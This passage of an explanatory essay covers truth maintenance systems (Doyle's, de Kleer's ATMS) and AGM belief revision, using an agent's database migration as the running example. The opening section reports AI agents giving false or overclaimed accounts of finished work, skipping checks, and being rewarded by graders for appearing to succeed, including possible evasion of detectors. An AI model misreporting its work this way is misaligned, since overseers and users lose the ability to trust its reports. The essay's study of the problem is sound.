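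According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 still falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, so a good score on one kind of report does not guarantee honesty in another. Anthropic also reviewed 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5 and found that the model had skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the same card.

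Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. That finding concerns falsehoods requested in a system prompt, not an agent's unprompted account of its own work.

### Whether training rewards the claim

The usual explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing false report, both get the same score, and on a long, tedious task the false report takes much less work. Often one score covers the whole attempt, so training reinforces a false sentence in an otherwise good run along with the rest.

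OverclaimBench distinguishes two ways training could lead to false reports. In specification gaming, the model makes false reports during training and graders reward them. In goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports. Training then never separates doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appears only when a real job requires more effort. Training transcripts could help distinguish the two explanations, since only specification gaming requires false reports that earned high scores.

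The most direct evidence concerns o3, an earlier OpenAI model that made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed this to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Its diagnosis is more credible because it could inspect its own training, but it covers only one model. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, in which a model trained to simulate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. The bias that Advani found in model judges would create the same incentive if developers used similar judges as graders.

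OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but when they left OverclaimBench reviews incomplete, their reports were still misleading 93.6% of the time. Perhaps they learned to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have skipped part of a task they could have done. The result may also have a cause other than reward.

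The reward explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing the reward and measuring the effect on reports. Yang and colleagues propose doing this by training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks the same. They add that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade the detector instead of reporting accurately.

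## Doyle's truth maintenance system

When a completion claim proves false, an agent has to work out which of its later conclusions to retract as well. In the 1970s, as a graduate student at MIT, Jon Doyle wrote a program that stores reasons for beliefs and uses them to decide, after each change, which beliefs to keep. He summarised it on a single page in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) and published a full account in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979).

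Part of the idea came from Stallman and Sussman's *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, which used recorded dependencies to trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. Doyle put the record-keeping into a separate module that any reasoning program could use. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the work that followed, McAllester (1990) thinks this separation mattered more than any particular mechanism.

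### Two programs

Doyle's design splits a reasoning program into a problem solver and a truth maintenance system. The problem solver draws conclusions about the subject, such as circuits or databases. The truth maintenance system keeps a node for each statement the problem solver registers with it, and labels the node "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it does not.

The maintenance system cannot interpret the statements. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993), a textbook that includes a working version, gives the example of a rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and a fact that Robbie is a graduate student. The problem solver concludes that Robbie is underpaid and overworked, but reports only that node 3 follows from nodes 1 and 2. The maintenance system can then keep node 3's label up to date, but it could not have drawn the conclusion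 itself.

For the same reason, out does not mean false. A statement and its negation are separate nodes, and Temple University's course notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* point out that they are unrelated until a justification connects them. If both are out, the program believes neither. The Gemini CLI agent missed this distinction when it declared Gupta's files lost.

### Reasons with two lists

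Doyle's main kind of justification is the support list, written SL(inlist)(outlist). It is valid when every node in the inlist is in and every node in the outlist is out.

If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node is a premise. If only the outlist is empty, the justification records an ordinary inference. In the migration example, B has the justification SL(M)(), which means the billing job may read the new table because the script copied all the orders. A node is an assumption if its current justification has something in its outlist, so that the node holds partly because some other node has no support. M is an assumption with the justification SL(R)(V). The agent concludes that the script copied all the orders because the exit code was 0 and no row count shows a gap. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can invalidate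 earlier conclusions.

A node may have several justifications but needs only one of them to be valid. T, the claim that the monthly total is right, has the justifications SL(B)() and SL(L)(), so either the billing job or the ledger check is enough to support it. If the agent had recorded SL(B L)() instead, T would need both. Plain dependency links from T to B and L would look the same in either case, so they could not show whether T would still be supported if B were retracted.

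The table adds two nodes to the example. C records the result of a row count, and X is the possibility that the count was faulty. The last three columns give the labels before the count, after it, and after somebody finds a fault in it.

| Node | Content | Justification | Before | After count | After fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | The script returned exit code 0 | SL()() | in | in | in |
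| C | The count returned 9,400 rows | SL()(), added after the count | out | in | in |
| X | The count was faulty | SL()(), added when the fault is found | out | out | in |
| V | A row count shows a gap | SL(C)(X), added after the count | out | in | out |
| M | The script copied all the orders | SL(R)(V) | in | out | in |
| B | The billing job may read the new table | SL(M)() | in | out | in |
| D | The agent may drop the old table | SL(M)() | in | out | in |
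| L | The ledger agrees with the monthly total | SL()() | in | in | in |
| T | The monthly total is right | SL(B)() and SL(L)() | in | in | in |

### Relabelling

Doyle described his algorithm informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, turned its core into exact pseudocode.

The system stores what each node's present label rests on. For an in node, this is the contents of one valid justification, its current support. For an out node, it is one obstacle per justification, meaning an inlist node that is out or an outlist node that is in. When the problem solver adds a justification, the system does the following:

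1. Store the justification. If its node is already in, stop, because an extra reason changes no labels.
2. If the justification is not valid, note the obstacle and stop.
3. Otherwise, collect the node and every other node whose present label rests on it, directly or through a chain.
4. Mark all of them as unknown.
5. Go through the marked nodes. Label a node in if one of its justifications is valid given the labels already settled, and store that justification as its support. Label it out if all its justifications are invalid. Each time a label is settled, look again at the unknown nodes that depend on it.
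6. Some nodes may still be unknown because they depend on one another. Label one in if it has a justification whose inlist is entirely in and whose outlist contains nothing that is in, on the guess that any unknown nodes there will turn out to be out. If there is no such justification, label it out. If a guess conflicts with a label that already relied on the opposite, mark the affected nodes as unknown and try again.

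Finally, the system checks whether any node that the problem solver has marked as a contradiction is now in.

Suppose the row count returns 9,400 orders. The problem solver adds C and then the justification SL(C)(X) for V. V is out and its new justification is valid, so the system collects V, then M (whose support includes V being out), then B and D. It also collects T if T's current support is B. It marks them all, then labels V in. M's only justification has V in its outlist, so M goes out, and then B and D go out too. T's justification through B is now invalid, but the one through L is valid, so T ends up in, with L as its support.

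If L had been T's current support from the start, the system would never have re-examined T. Step 3 follows only current supports, so a belief requires no work while its current support is unaffected.

### Why support must not be circular

Marking every affected node before relabelling any of them may seem wasteful, since it would be quicker to look for another justification for M as soon as its current one fails.

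Suppose the agent concludes from M that the migration is finished and writes this in a handover file. This conclusion is node H, with justification SL(M)(). In a later session, the agent reads the file and reasons that if the migration is finished, the script must have copied all the orders. It gives M a second justification, SL(H)(). When V comes in, M loses its first justification. The quick method then checks the second one and leaves M in because H is still in. H depends on M, so it stays in too. Each node is now supported only by the other, and no longer by the exit code that first justified M.

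Doyle's algorithm avoids this because H is one of the marked nodes. When the system examines M, H is unknown, so H cannot support anything. Neither node can be labeled in first, so step 6 labels both out. Forbus and de Kleer use a network of the same shape to warn against the quick method. Their own procedure also has two phases, first labeling out everything that rested on the retracted assumption and only then looking for other support.

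Beck defines the requirement formally in terms of *S*, the set of nodes that are in. A justification with inlist *I* and outlist *O* is valid in *S* if every member of *I* belongs to *S* and no member of *O* does. *S* is closed if it contains every node that has a justification valid in *S*. It is founded if its nodes can be ordered so that each has a justification valid in *S* whose inlist contains only earlier nodes. A labelling is admissible if *S* is closed and founded. With V in, a set containing M and H can be closed, since each justifies the other, but it cannot be founded because neither can come first.

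Agents that write summaries from their notes, and later notes from their summaries, will constantly produce such loops. The loops do no harm as long as the system records that the second note came from the first. If the later session instead records H as a premise because it appears in the file, the loop disappears from the network and M appears to have independent support.

### When the correction is itself wrong

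Now suppose an engineer finds that the count was wrong because it ran on a replica, a second copy of the database that had not yet caught up with the main one. The problem solver then adds X as a premise.

V depended on C being in and X being out, so V goes out. The system had recorded that V was keeping M out, so it now re-examines M, finds that SL(R)(V) is valid again, and brings M in. B and D then come in too. The system doesn't re-examine T, which still depends on L. The problem solver doesn't have to repeat its reasoning about billing or the old table, because the network kept the justifications.

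Doyle calls this reasoned retraction. The program withdraws a belief by supplying a reason against it, and if that reason fails, the belief returns. An agent that had deleted M, B and D from its memory would have to work them out again. C stays in throughout, which is also correct, because someone did run a count and it returned 9,400.

Forbus and de Kleer give an engineering example of the work this can save. A design program runs a computationally intensive numerical simulation that depends on two of its choices, abandons those choices, and later returns to them. A program that discards everything when it backtracks must rerun the simulation, but one that stored the justification can restore the result at once.

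M comes back in with only the evidence it had before, an exit code. If the engineer has since counted the rows in the right table and found 10,000, that count is better evidence, and the problem solver should add it as a second justification. The network also does not track time. If customers placed fifty more orders in the old table while M was out, M would still come back in unless the agent had put "the old table has changed since the copy" in the outlist of M's justification.

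### Contradictions nobody foresaw

V could defeat M directly because the agent had put V in M's outlist in advance. Often the evidence against a belief is something the agent had not listed.

Suppose nobody counts the rows, but a customer complains that her order has vanished. The agent finds that the order is not in the new table (Q, a premise). It has assumed from a confirmation email that the order was in the old table (G), an assumption that holds unless she cancelled the order before the database saved it. Q, G and M cannot all be true, so the problem solver gives a contradiction node the justification SL(Q G M)(), and the contradiction comes in.

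A simple program would undo its most recent assumption and try again, which is called chronological backtracking. If the most recent assumption was that tonight's backup will run, undoing it leaves the contradiction in place. Dependency-directed backtracking follows the current supports backwards from the contradiction and collects the assumptions it finds, in this case M and G. It doesn't reach the backup assumption because the contradiction doesn't depend on it.

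Doyle's program then creates a new node, a nogood, which records that M and G cannot both hold. It supports the nogood with a second kind of justification, the conditional proof, which is valid when one belief follows from certain others. The nogood therefore depends on Q but not on M or G, and it stays in after one of them goes out. Doyle explains that the program can then avoid repeating the failure.

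Finally, the program picks one of the assumptions as the culprit and brings in a node from its outlist. If it picks M, it gives V a justification whose inlist contains the nogood and G. V comes in, so M and the contradiction go out. If the agent later learns that the customer did cancel, G goes out, V loses its support, and M automatically comes back in.

V is the statement that a row count shows a gap, but nobody has counted the rows. The program gave V a reason only because V was the available way to remove M. De Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986), which instead labels each belief with sets of assumptions, similarly describes the conventional procedure as finding absent justifications whose addition would remove the contradiction. Adding a reason this way is harmless in a puzzle, but in an agent's memory it amounts to a false completion claim produced by the retraction machinery.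 The fix is to word outlist nodes as conditions ("some orders are missing") and never as completed checks.

The choice of culprit is the weakest part of the method. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, says that his program used a heuristic based on the structure of the arguments supporting the contradiction. That structure doesn't show whether an exit code is better evidence than a confirmation email. The example program in Forbus and de Kleer lists the assumptions and lets the user choose which to retract. They also warn that one retraction may not be enough, because another argument that rests on different assumptions may also support the contradiction. For an agent with tools, it is usually best to count the rows instead of choosing between the exit code and the email.

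### A simpler version

Forbus and de Kleer's own justification-based system has no outlists. The problem solver marks certain nodes as assumptions and switches them on and off itself. M would depend on R and on an assumption that there is no gap. When the count came back, the problem solver would have to retract that assumption explicitly, but B and D would still go out automatically.

Retracted assumptions no longer return automatically. Forbus and de Kleer describe three default assumptions, 1, 2 and 3, which a program should hold whenever they cause no contradiction. A contradiction appears, and the problem solver retracts 1. It then finds that 2 and 3 contradict each other, and retracts 2. Assumption 1 would now cause no contradiction, but it stays out until a helper procedure tries to restore the retracted defaults. If the first contradiction was between 1 and 2, Doyle's program would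 have recorded that 1 was out because 2 was in, so it would have restored 1 as soon as 2 went out.

Forbus and de Kleer omit outlists from their book and call systems that have them "surprisingly hard to use". McAllester reports that most practical applications, such as fault diagnosis, did not use them.

### Cost and odd loops

Without outlists, relabelling takes little computation. McAllester gives a method that takes time proportional to the total size of the stored constraints, if they have a suitable form, as ordinary justifications do.

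Outlists make the problem much harder. In 1983 Doyle showed that a program can check a proposed labelling in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of components, but he did not know whether it could always construct one efficiently. Beck reports that in 1990 Charles Elkan proved that deciding whether a network has any admissible labelling is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem remains NP-complete even if the program already has an admissible labelling and adds just one justification.

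Loops that pass through outlists cause the difficulty. Suppose one justification supports using the old table unless the new one is in use, and another supports using the new table unless the old one is in use. This loop passes through two outlists and has two admissible labellings, and nothing in the network favours either. Doyle wanted his program to choose the labelling that changed the fewest beliefs, but he had no efficient way to guarantee this and settled for an approximation.

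A loop that passes through an odd number of outlists may have no admissible labelling. Suppose the agent has seen this script fail so often that it adds a rule that a count will show a gap whenever it concludes that the script copied everything. V now has SL(M)(), and M still has SL(R)(V). If M is in, V is in, so M must be out. If M is out, V has no support, so M must be in. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm never stops on a loop like this. It does stop on the smallest odd loop, a node with only itself in its outlist, but it labels the node in, which is inadmissible.

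Beck also found that the algorithm can run forever even when the network has an admissible labelling, if it keeps revisiting the nodes in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order avoids this in practice. Odd loops are harder to fix, though a program could trace the links before accepting a new justification and reject any that would complete an odd loop. This check would sometimes reject a harmless justification, since other support can settle the labels in a loop.

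Forbus and de Kleer advise against using a truth maintenance system when inferences take very little time to repeat, because looking up the stored reasons can then take longer than inferring again. They also note that the network fills up with justifications that no longer matter. Neither objection matters much for an agent that would otherwise have to repeat an hour of tests.

### What the agent has to supply

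In 1983 Doyle suggested the name "reason maintenance" as less deceptive than "truth maintenance". He added that his program "does not maintain consistency of beliefs in any important sense". It only ensures that the labels agree with the justifications. If nobody counts the rows, M stays in with a valid justification even though 600 orders are missing.

A truth maintenance system would not have caught the Gemini CLI agent's mistake about the new folder either. But once someone had listed the desktop's contents, the system would have withdrawn the agent's report and the basis for the agent's attempt to move the files back.

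The system also depends on the problem solver for every reason it stores, except the justifications it adds when backtracking. This was little burden in the 1970s, because the problem solver applied explicit rules and could report exactly which statements each conclusion had used. A language model instead produces a conclusion from everything in its context window. If asked for its reasons, it writes more text, which may be inaccurate.

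If the agent records reasons incorrectly, it can retract the wrong beliefs or keep ones it should retract. If it records D as a premise and forgets that D rests on M, D stays in when M goes out, and a later session drops the table. If it lists everything in its context as a reason for D, D goes out whenever anything changes. If it fails to record that the ledger check took its figures from the new table, T stays in because the check wrongly appears to support it. Some recent designs for language-model agents try to record these links as the work proceeds. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) takes up an older dispute about whether a rational agent needs to store reasons at all.

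Forbus and de Kleer explain that a program cannot simply remove a belief that still has a valid justification, but has to defeat the justification. This restriction used to annoy programmers, but it looks more useful for agents. To drop M, an agent would have to record what was wrong with the inference from the exit code, which would stop a later session from repeating that inference.

### What has already happened

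Suppose the agent dropped the old table before anybody counted, and recorded this as a new node, Z. The evidence for Z is the output of the command, so Z should be a premise. When V comes in, D goes out and Z stays in. Z should stay in, because the table is gone. Every label in the network is then correct, but nothing indicates that anything needs repair.

It would be worse to give Z the justification SL(D)() on the grounds that the agent dropped the table because it had permission. Permission explains why the agent dropped the table but isn't evidence that it did. When D went out, Z would go out too, and a later session might plan to fetch the 600 missing orders from a table that no longer exists. An agent therefore has to keep its reasons for an action separate from its evidence that it took the action.

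An outlist can partly fill the gap. The problem solver can add a node for "the dropped table needs attention", with the justification SL(Z)(D). This justification is valid when the agent has dropped the table and no longer has grounds for doing so. The node comes in as soon as M fails, and if the count turns out to be faulty, D comes back in and the node goes out. The node can also give false alarms, because it comes in even if permission was valid when the agent dropped the table and only expired afterwards.

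Something still has to act on the warning. Forbus and de Kleer let the problem solver attach rules to a node that run when the node comes in or goes out. They consider the rules that run when a node goes out probably the least useful, and they may well be right about a program that only reasons. But if an agent deletes tables and sends bills, the repair would have to start with a rule that runs when D goes out, and the problem solver would have to work out what that rule should do.

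## De Kleer's assumption-based system

Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time, so to learn what would go out if M failed, an agent has to make M fail and let the program relabel the network. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a system that can answer this question without changing any belief, because it stores with each belief the sets of assumptions from which that belief follows.

### Objections to a single set of beliefs

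De Kleer had written programs that look for faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works and predicts how the circuit will behave. Since some component is broken, the predictions eventually conflict, and the program needs to keep the conflicting predictions side by side to find the fault. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes several ways systems like Doyle's hindered such programs.

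They show only one solution at a time, so a program cannot compare two. They also set aside too much after a contradiction. If two assumptions conflict, only the conclusions that need both are undermined, but Doyle's program drops one of the assumptions and stops work on everything that follows from it alone. Trying out a different assumption temporarily is also awkward, because the only direct way is to introduce a contradiction, which the program cannot later remove.

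Returning to an abandoned assumption causes a further problem. Suppose an agent plans two long test runs under an assumption, finishes the first, and then abandons the assumption because of a contradiction. If the agent later readopts the assumption, it recovers the first run's result, but the second run never happened. The agent must either repeat its work to look for gaps or risk missing one.

De Kleer argues that conclusions untouched by a contradiction remain useful. The standard argument for consistency is that in classical logic a contradiction lets one prove anything, but he replies that few programs would go on to derive everything. He thinks people insisted on consistency because it took a lot of work to identify which conclusions a contradiction affected.

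### Environments, contexts and labels

An assumption in de Kleer's system is a decision to take something for granted. The migration example needs two:

- A1: exit code 0 means every row was copied.
- A2: the ledger is right.

An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {A1} or {A1, A2}. A belief holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the stored justifications. If a contradiction follows from them, the environment is a nogood. A context is a consistent environment plus everything that follows from it. Justifications in this system have no outlists.

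Each belief has a label, which is a set of environments. The label {{A1}, {A2}} means either assumption is enough, while {{A1, A2}} means the belief needs both. A premise has the label {{}} because it depends on no assumptions. An empty label, {}, means no consistent set of assumptions yet supports the belief.

De Kleer requires four properties of every label:

- **Consistent:** no environment in it is a nogood.
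- **Sound:** the belief follows from each environment in it.
- **Complete:** every consistent environment in which the belief holds contains one of the label's environments.
- **Minimal:** no environment in it contains another.

An unsound label would let an agent keep a belief that has lost its support, and an incomplete one would make it give up a belief that is still supported. When a label has all four properties, De Kleer's program can check whether a belief holds under a given set of assumptions just by testing whether the set includes all the assumptions in one of the belief's environments. It stores each environment as a string of bits, one per assumption, which makes this test very fast.

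### Computing a label

When the problem solver adds a justification, the system computes the new label as follows:

1. Take one environment from the label of each antecedent (the beliefs the justification rests on) and form their union. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Pool the results with those from the belief's other justifications.
3. Delete any environment that contains another one in the pool, and any that contains a nogood.
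4. If the label has changed, repeat the process for every belief that rests on this one.

De Kleer's example has five assumptions, A to E, and one nogood, {A, B, E}. The equation x + y = 1 has the label {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, and x = 1 has the label {{A, C}, {D, E}}. Together they imply y = 0. Combining each set in the first label with each set in the second gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The second is dropped because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first, so y = 0 gets the label {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

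The table shows the labels in the migration example. It adds a belief K, which rests on both B and T.

| Node | Content | Rests on | Label before V | Label after V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | The script returned exit code 0 | Premise | {{}} | {{}} |
| L | The ledger agrees with the monthly total | Premise | {{}} | {{}} |
| M | The script copied all the orders | R and A1 | {{A1}} | {} |
| B | The billing job may read the new table | M | {{A1}} | {} |
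| D | The agent may drop the old table | M | {{A1}} | {} |
| T | The monthly total is right | B, or L and A2 | {{A1}, {A2}} | {{A2}} |
| K | The agent may send the monthly bills | B and T | {{A1}} | {} |
| V | A row count shows a gap | Premise, once someone counts | {} | {{}} |

For K, the unions are {A1} and {A1, A2}, and the system deletes the second because it contains the first. When V arrives, the problem solver records that V and M contradict each other. V depends on no assumptions and M depends on A1, so {A1} becomes a nogood and the system removes it from every label. The labels of M, B, D and K are then empty, while T keeps the ledger.

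Circular reasons cause no trouble. H, the note in the handover file, has the label {{A1}} because it came from M. If a later session uses H as a second reason for M, M's label stays the same because it already contains {A1}. Once {A1} is a nogood, the labels of both M and H are empty.

### When the count may be wrong

Recording V as a premise is risky, because the count might have run on a replica that had not caught up. De Kleer's program can delete a justification, but he advises against it. If the justification led to a nogood, deleting it can mean restoring other nogoods that this nogood had made redundant and revisiting every label in the network. He recommends adding a separate assumption to any justification that might fail, so that the problem solver can retract the justification later by contradicting that assumption.

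The agent should therefore add A3, "the count ran on the right table", and make V depend on it. V then has the label {{A3}}, M keeps {{A1}}, and the contradiction between them produces the nogood {A1, A3}. The system records that the two assumptions cannot both hold and leaves the agent to decide which to reject, whereas Doyle's program would choose one itself.

The agent can now compare two branches. Under {A1, A2}, the copy is complete and the agent may drop the old table. Under {A2, A3}, orders are missing and the agent may not drop it. T holds in both branches, so the agent can rely on the monthly total before settling the dispute. If an engineer then finds that the count did run on the replica, {A3} becomes a nogood and V's label becomes empty. M needs no relabelling because its label never changed.

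This convenience also creates a safety risk. While the dispute is open, D has a nonempty label, so an agent that checks only whether the label is nonempty would drop the table. The agent has to check whether D holds under the assumptions it is prepared to act on.

### Asking what would fall

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, lists what-if analysis and rapid switching between sets of assumptions among the advantages of de Kleer's design. For an agent, these are most useful just before an irreversible action. The agent can remove A1 from its assumptions and see that T survives but M, B, D and K do not. It can also read D's label and find that permission to delete a table depends entirely on what an exit code means, so it has good reason to count the rows before deleting.

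The question has to be about assumptions, though. M's label contains only {A1}, so if M is false, A1 is too. If M had also needed a second assumption, M being false would mean only that at least one of the two was false, and the agent could not tell which other beliefs to give up.

In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that run experiments and write papers. For each claim, their ledger stores alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient on its own, which they note correspond to de Kleer's labels. They tested the ledger on 815 corrections to artificial research records, and each time it identified exactly the claims that had lost their support. A version with plain links from claims to single pieces of evidence found only 20.5% of these claims because it treated every link as sufficient, so a claim that needed both an experiment and a robustness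 check still counted as supported after losing one. Another method flagged everything downstream of the correction, wrongly including 30.3% of the valid claims that had other support.

Those percentages depend on the mix of cases. Kumar and colleagues generated the cases themselves, and some were of kinds that plain links cannot represent. They also built ten cases around real corrections to scientific software. The ledger's sets of evidence gave the right answer in all ten, plain links in six, and flagging everything downstream in four.

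The ledger was sensitive to errors in its records. With 5% of the true links missing, it failed to block 17.2% of the statements it should have blocked. Adding false links to 10% caused it to miss 23.4%, because an extra link can look like alternative support.

In a further test, simple versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems both identified the right items in all 3,600 artificial revisions. So labels don't improve accuracy for an agent that only needs to identify what to withdraw after a claim has failed. They help with the queries it can make before then.

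### How labels grow

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so twenty assumptions allow more than a million. De Kleer nevertheless thought his system practical with a thousand assumptions. The system never lists all the environments, and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. He considered it quite hard to construct a problem that would force the system to go through every environment.

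But labels can become unmanageably large long before that. Suppose an agent concludes that a program is ready to release because twenty checks have passed, and each check has two independent grounds, say a test run and a reviewer's approval, either of which may be mistaken. The conclusion then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal environments, even though the example involves only 21 beliefs and 40 assumptions.

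*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) deals with such label explosions by turning a belief N into an assumption when its label is about to become too large. The system replaces the label with {{N}} and stores the old environments separately, so beliefs that rest on N inherit a single environment from it. When the problem solver checks whether something holds under certain assumptions, the system first adds every other assumption that follows from them, including N if it does, and then does the usual test.

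The saving depends on the problem. On a model of a mechanical linkage, the average label shrank from 9.91 environments to 1.46 and the running time fell from 479.9 seconds to 244.4. On a simpler model of liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5. The method moves work from recording reasons to answering queries. An agent could still check quickly whether D survives without A1. Listing all the original assumptions behind D would be harder, because the system would have to expand the compressed label. DeCoste and Collins acknowledge that some diagnostic programs need that list.

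### Keeping to one branch

A program can also waste effort by pursuing every branch that remains consistent. *Focusing the ATMS* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1988) gives the example of a chip designer's assistant that starts with one semiconductor technology and must then switch to another. The program keeps elaborating the first design because it is still consistent, although nobody wants it any more.

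Their remedy is a focus environment, the set of assumptions behind the current task. A rule runs only if its conditions follow from the focus. When they added irrelevant premises to a set of logic problems, the system ran the same number of rules under this strategy but more under the two older ones. The system still updates labels everywhere, including those irrelevant to the current task.

They also let the problem solver attach a procedure to an environment. The procedure runs if that environment ever becomes contradictory, even when the program is busy with something else. This would help an agent that had moved on from the migration hours before somebody counted the rows. Forbus and de Kleer advise that such a procedure should change only the program's record of the task that installed it. In the migration, the procedure could reopen the task and let the agent choose the repair.

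All of this complicates a design that was already hard to connect to a working program. Paulokat (1992), introducing the workshop report *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, observed that reason maintenance had great potential in theory but caused many problems in practice when integrated with a problem solver. De Kleer wrote that his system suits tasks that require all the solutions, while older systems suit tasks that require one. Most agents need only one working migration, so labels seem most worthwhile for the few assumptions behind an irreversible step.

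### Actions and changes in the world

Labels, like Doyle's network, do not track time. Suppose the agent records as a premise that the old table exists, drops the table, and then records as a premise that the table does not exist. Both premises were true when the agent recorded them, but together they form a contradiction that rests on no assumptions. De Kleer treats such a contradiction as an error to report to the user.

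The agent therefore has to say when each statement holds. "The old table existed before the drop" and "the old table does not exist after the drop" are compatible. But the agent then needs a reason to carry any fact forward in time, such as an assumption that nothing has removed the table since. Dropping the table contradicts this assumption but not the earlier fact. Giving up A1, by contrast, changes nothing in the database but changes what the agent believes about the copy at every moment, including the past.

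Researchers soon applied the method to planning. Morris and Nado's *Representing Actions with an Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance System* (1986) used it to represent the effects of actions, and Forbus and de Kleer's textbook builds a planner on it. Earlier programs arranged contexts in a tree, with separate branches for alternative courses of action. Morris and Nado also allowed branches to merge, and used the truth maintenance system to detect inconsistent merged contexts. Two sub-agents could produce an inconsistent merge if one dropped the old table while the other pointed the billing job back at it. Morris and Nado concluded that truth maintenance systems needed a more elaborate treatment of contradiction. The sub-agent example suggests one reason, since the conflict may mean only that the two actions are incompatible, not that any assumption about the world was false.

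A planner can also treat a possible action as an assumption. Let A4 be "the copy missed some orders" and A5 be "the agent drops the old table", and suppose there is no backup. The belief that orders are permanently lost then has the label {{A4, A5}}. The agent may be unable to rule out A4 before acting, but it can tell from the label that leaving the old table in place avoids the loss even if A4 is true.

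Once the agent has run the command, it should record A5 as a premise, which shrinks the label to {{A4}}. When someone counts the rows and confirms the gap, A4 also becomes a premise and the label becomes {{}}. The loss now holds in every environment, so no change of assumptions will remove it, and the agent would have to find the missing orders somewhere else.

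## The AGM theory of belief revision

Doyle and de Kleer built programs that store reasons. In the same period, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson studied how beliefs should rationally change, regardless of the program, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked on changes to legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Their theory, known as AGM, uses logic and a ranking of beliefs to determine which beliefs to give up, without recording the reasons for them. In the migration example, this is enough to retract M but not to determine what happens to B.

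### Belief sets and three operations

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logic. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. If the agent believes M (the script copied all the orders), it also believes "M, or it is raining in Lima" and infinitely many other uninteresting sentences. No real agent believes all of these, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as everything an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

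An agent can change K in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

If an engineer discovers that the script always returns exit code 0, the agent should contract by M, because M has lost its support but may still be true. If an accurate row count shows a gap, the agent should revise by ¬M (not M).

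The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To revise by ¬M, the agent first contracts by M and then adds ¬M. Expansion is easy, so the difficulty lies in contraction.

### The postulates

Many different contractions would remove M. AGM does not pick one, but sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational contraction should meet.

| Contraction | In symbols | In words |
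|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is closed under logic |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent no longer believes p |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up something it never believed changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference |
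| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores everything the agent lost |

The recovery postulate is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs. Without it, an agent could satisfy the other five postulates by forgetting everything except logical truths whenever it gave up a belief.

Revision has six basic postulates of its own, which researchers often number.

| Revision | In symbols | In words |
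|---|---|---|
| Closure (K∗1) | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is closed under logic |
| Success (K∗2) | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes p |
| Inclusion (K∗3) | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It gains nothing except p and what follows from p and K |
| Vacuity (K∗4) | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent loses nothing |
| Consistency (K∗5) | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent does not end up with a contradiction |
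| Extensionality (K∗6) | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of p makes no difference |

Success is the most controversial of these postulates because it requires an agent to always accept new information over conflicting beliefs. An agent that revises by the result of the row count must accept that result even if the count ran on an out-of-date copy of the database.

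### Choosing what to give up

M follows from R (the script returned exit code 0) and A1 (exit code 0 means every row was copied). To stop believing M, the agent must drop at least one of them, and logic alone does not determine which.

AGM settles such choices with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. The more entrenched a belief is, the more reluctant the agent is to give it up. Writing p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", Gärdenfors requires that:

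- if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r;
- if q follows from p, then p ≤ q, since the agent cannot drop q and keep p;
- "p and q" is at least as entrenched as p or as q, since dropping it means dropping one of them;
- sentences the agent does not believe rank lowest;
- only logical truths rank highest.

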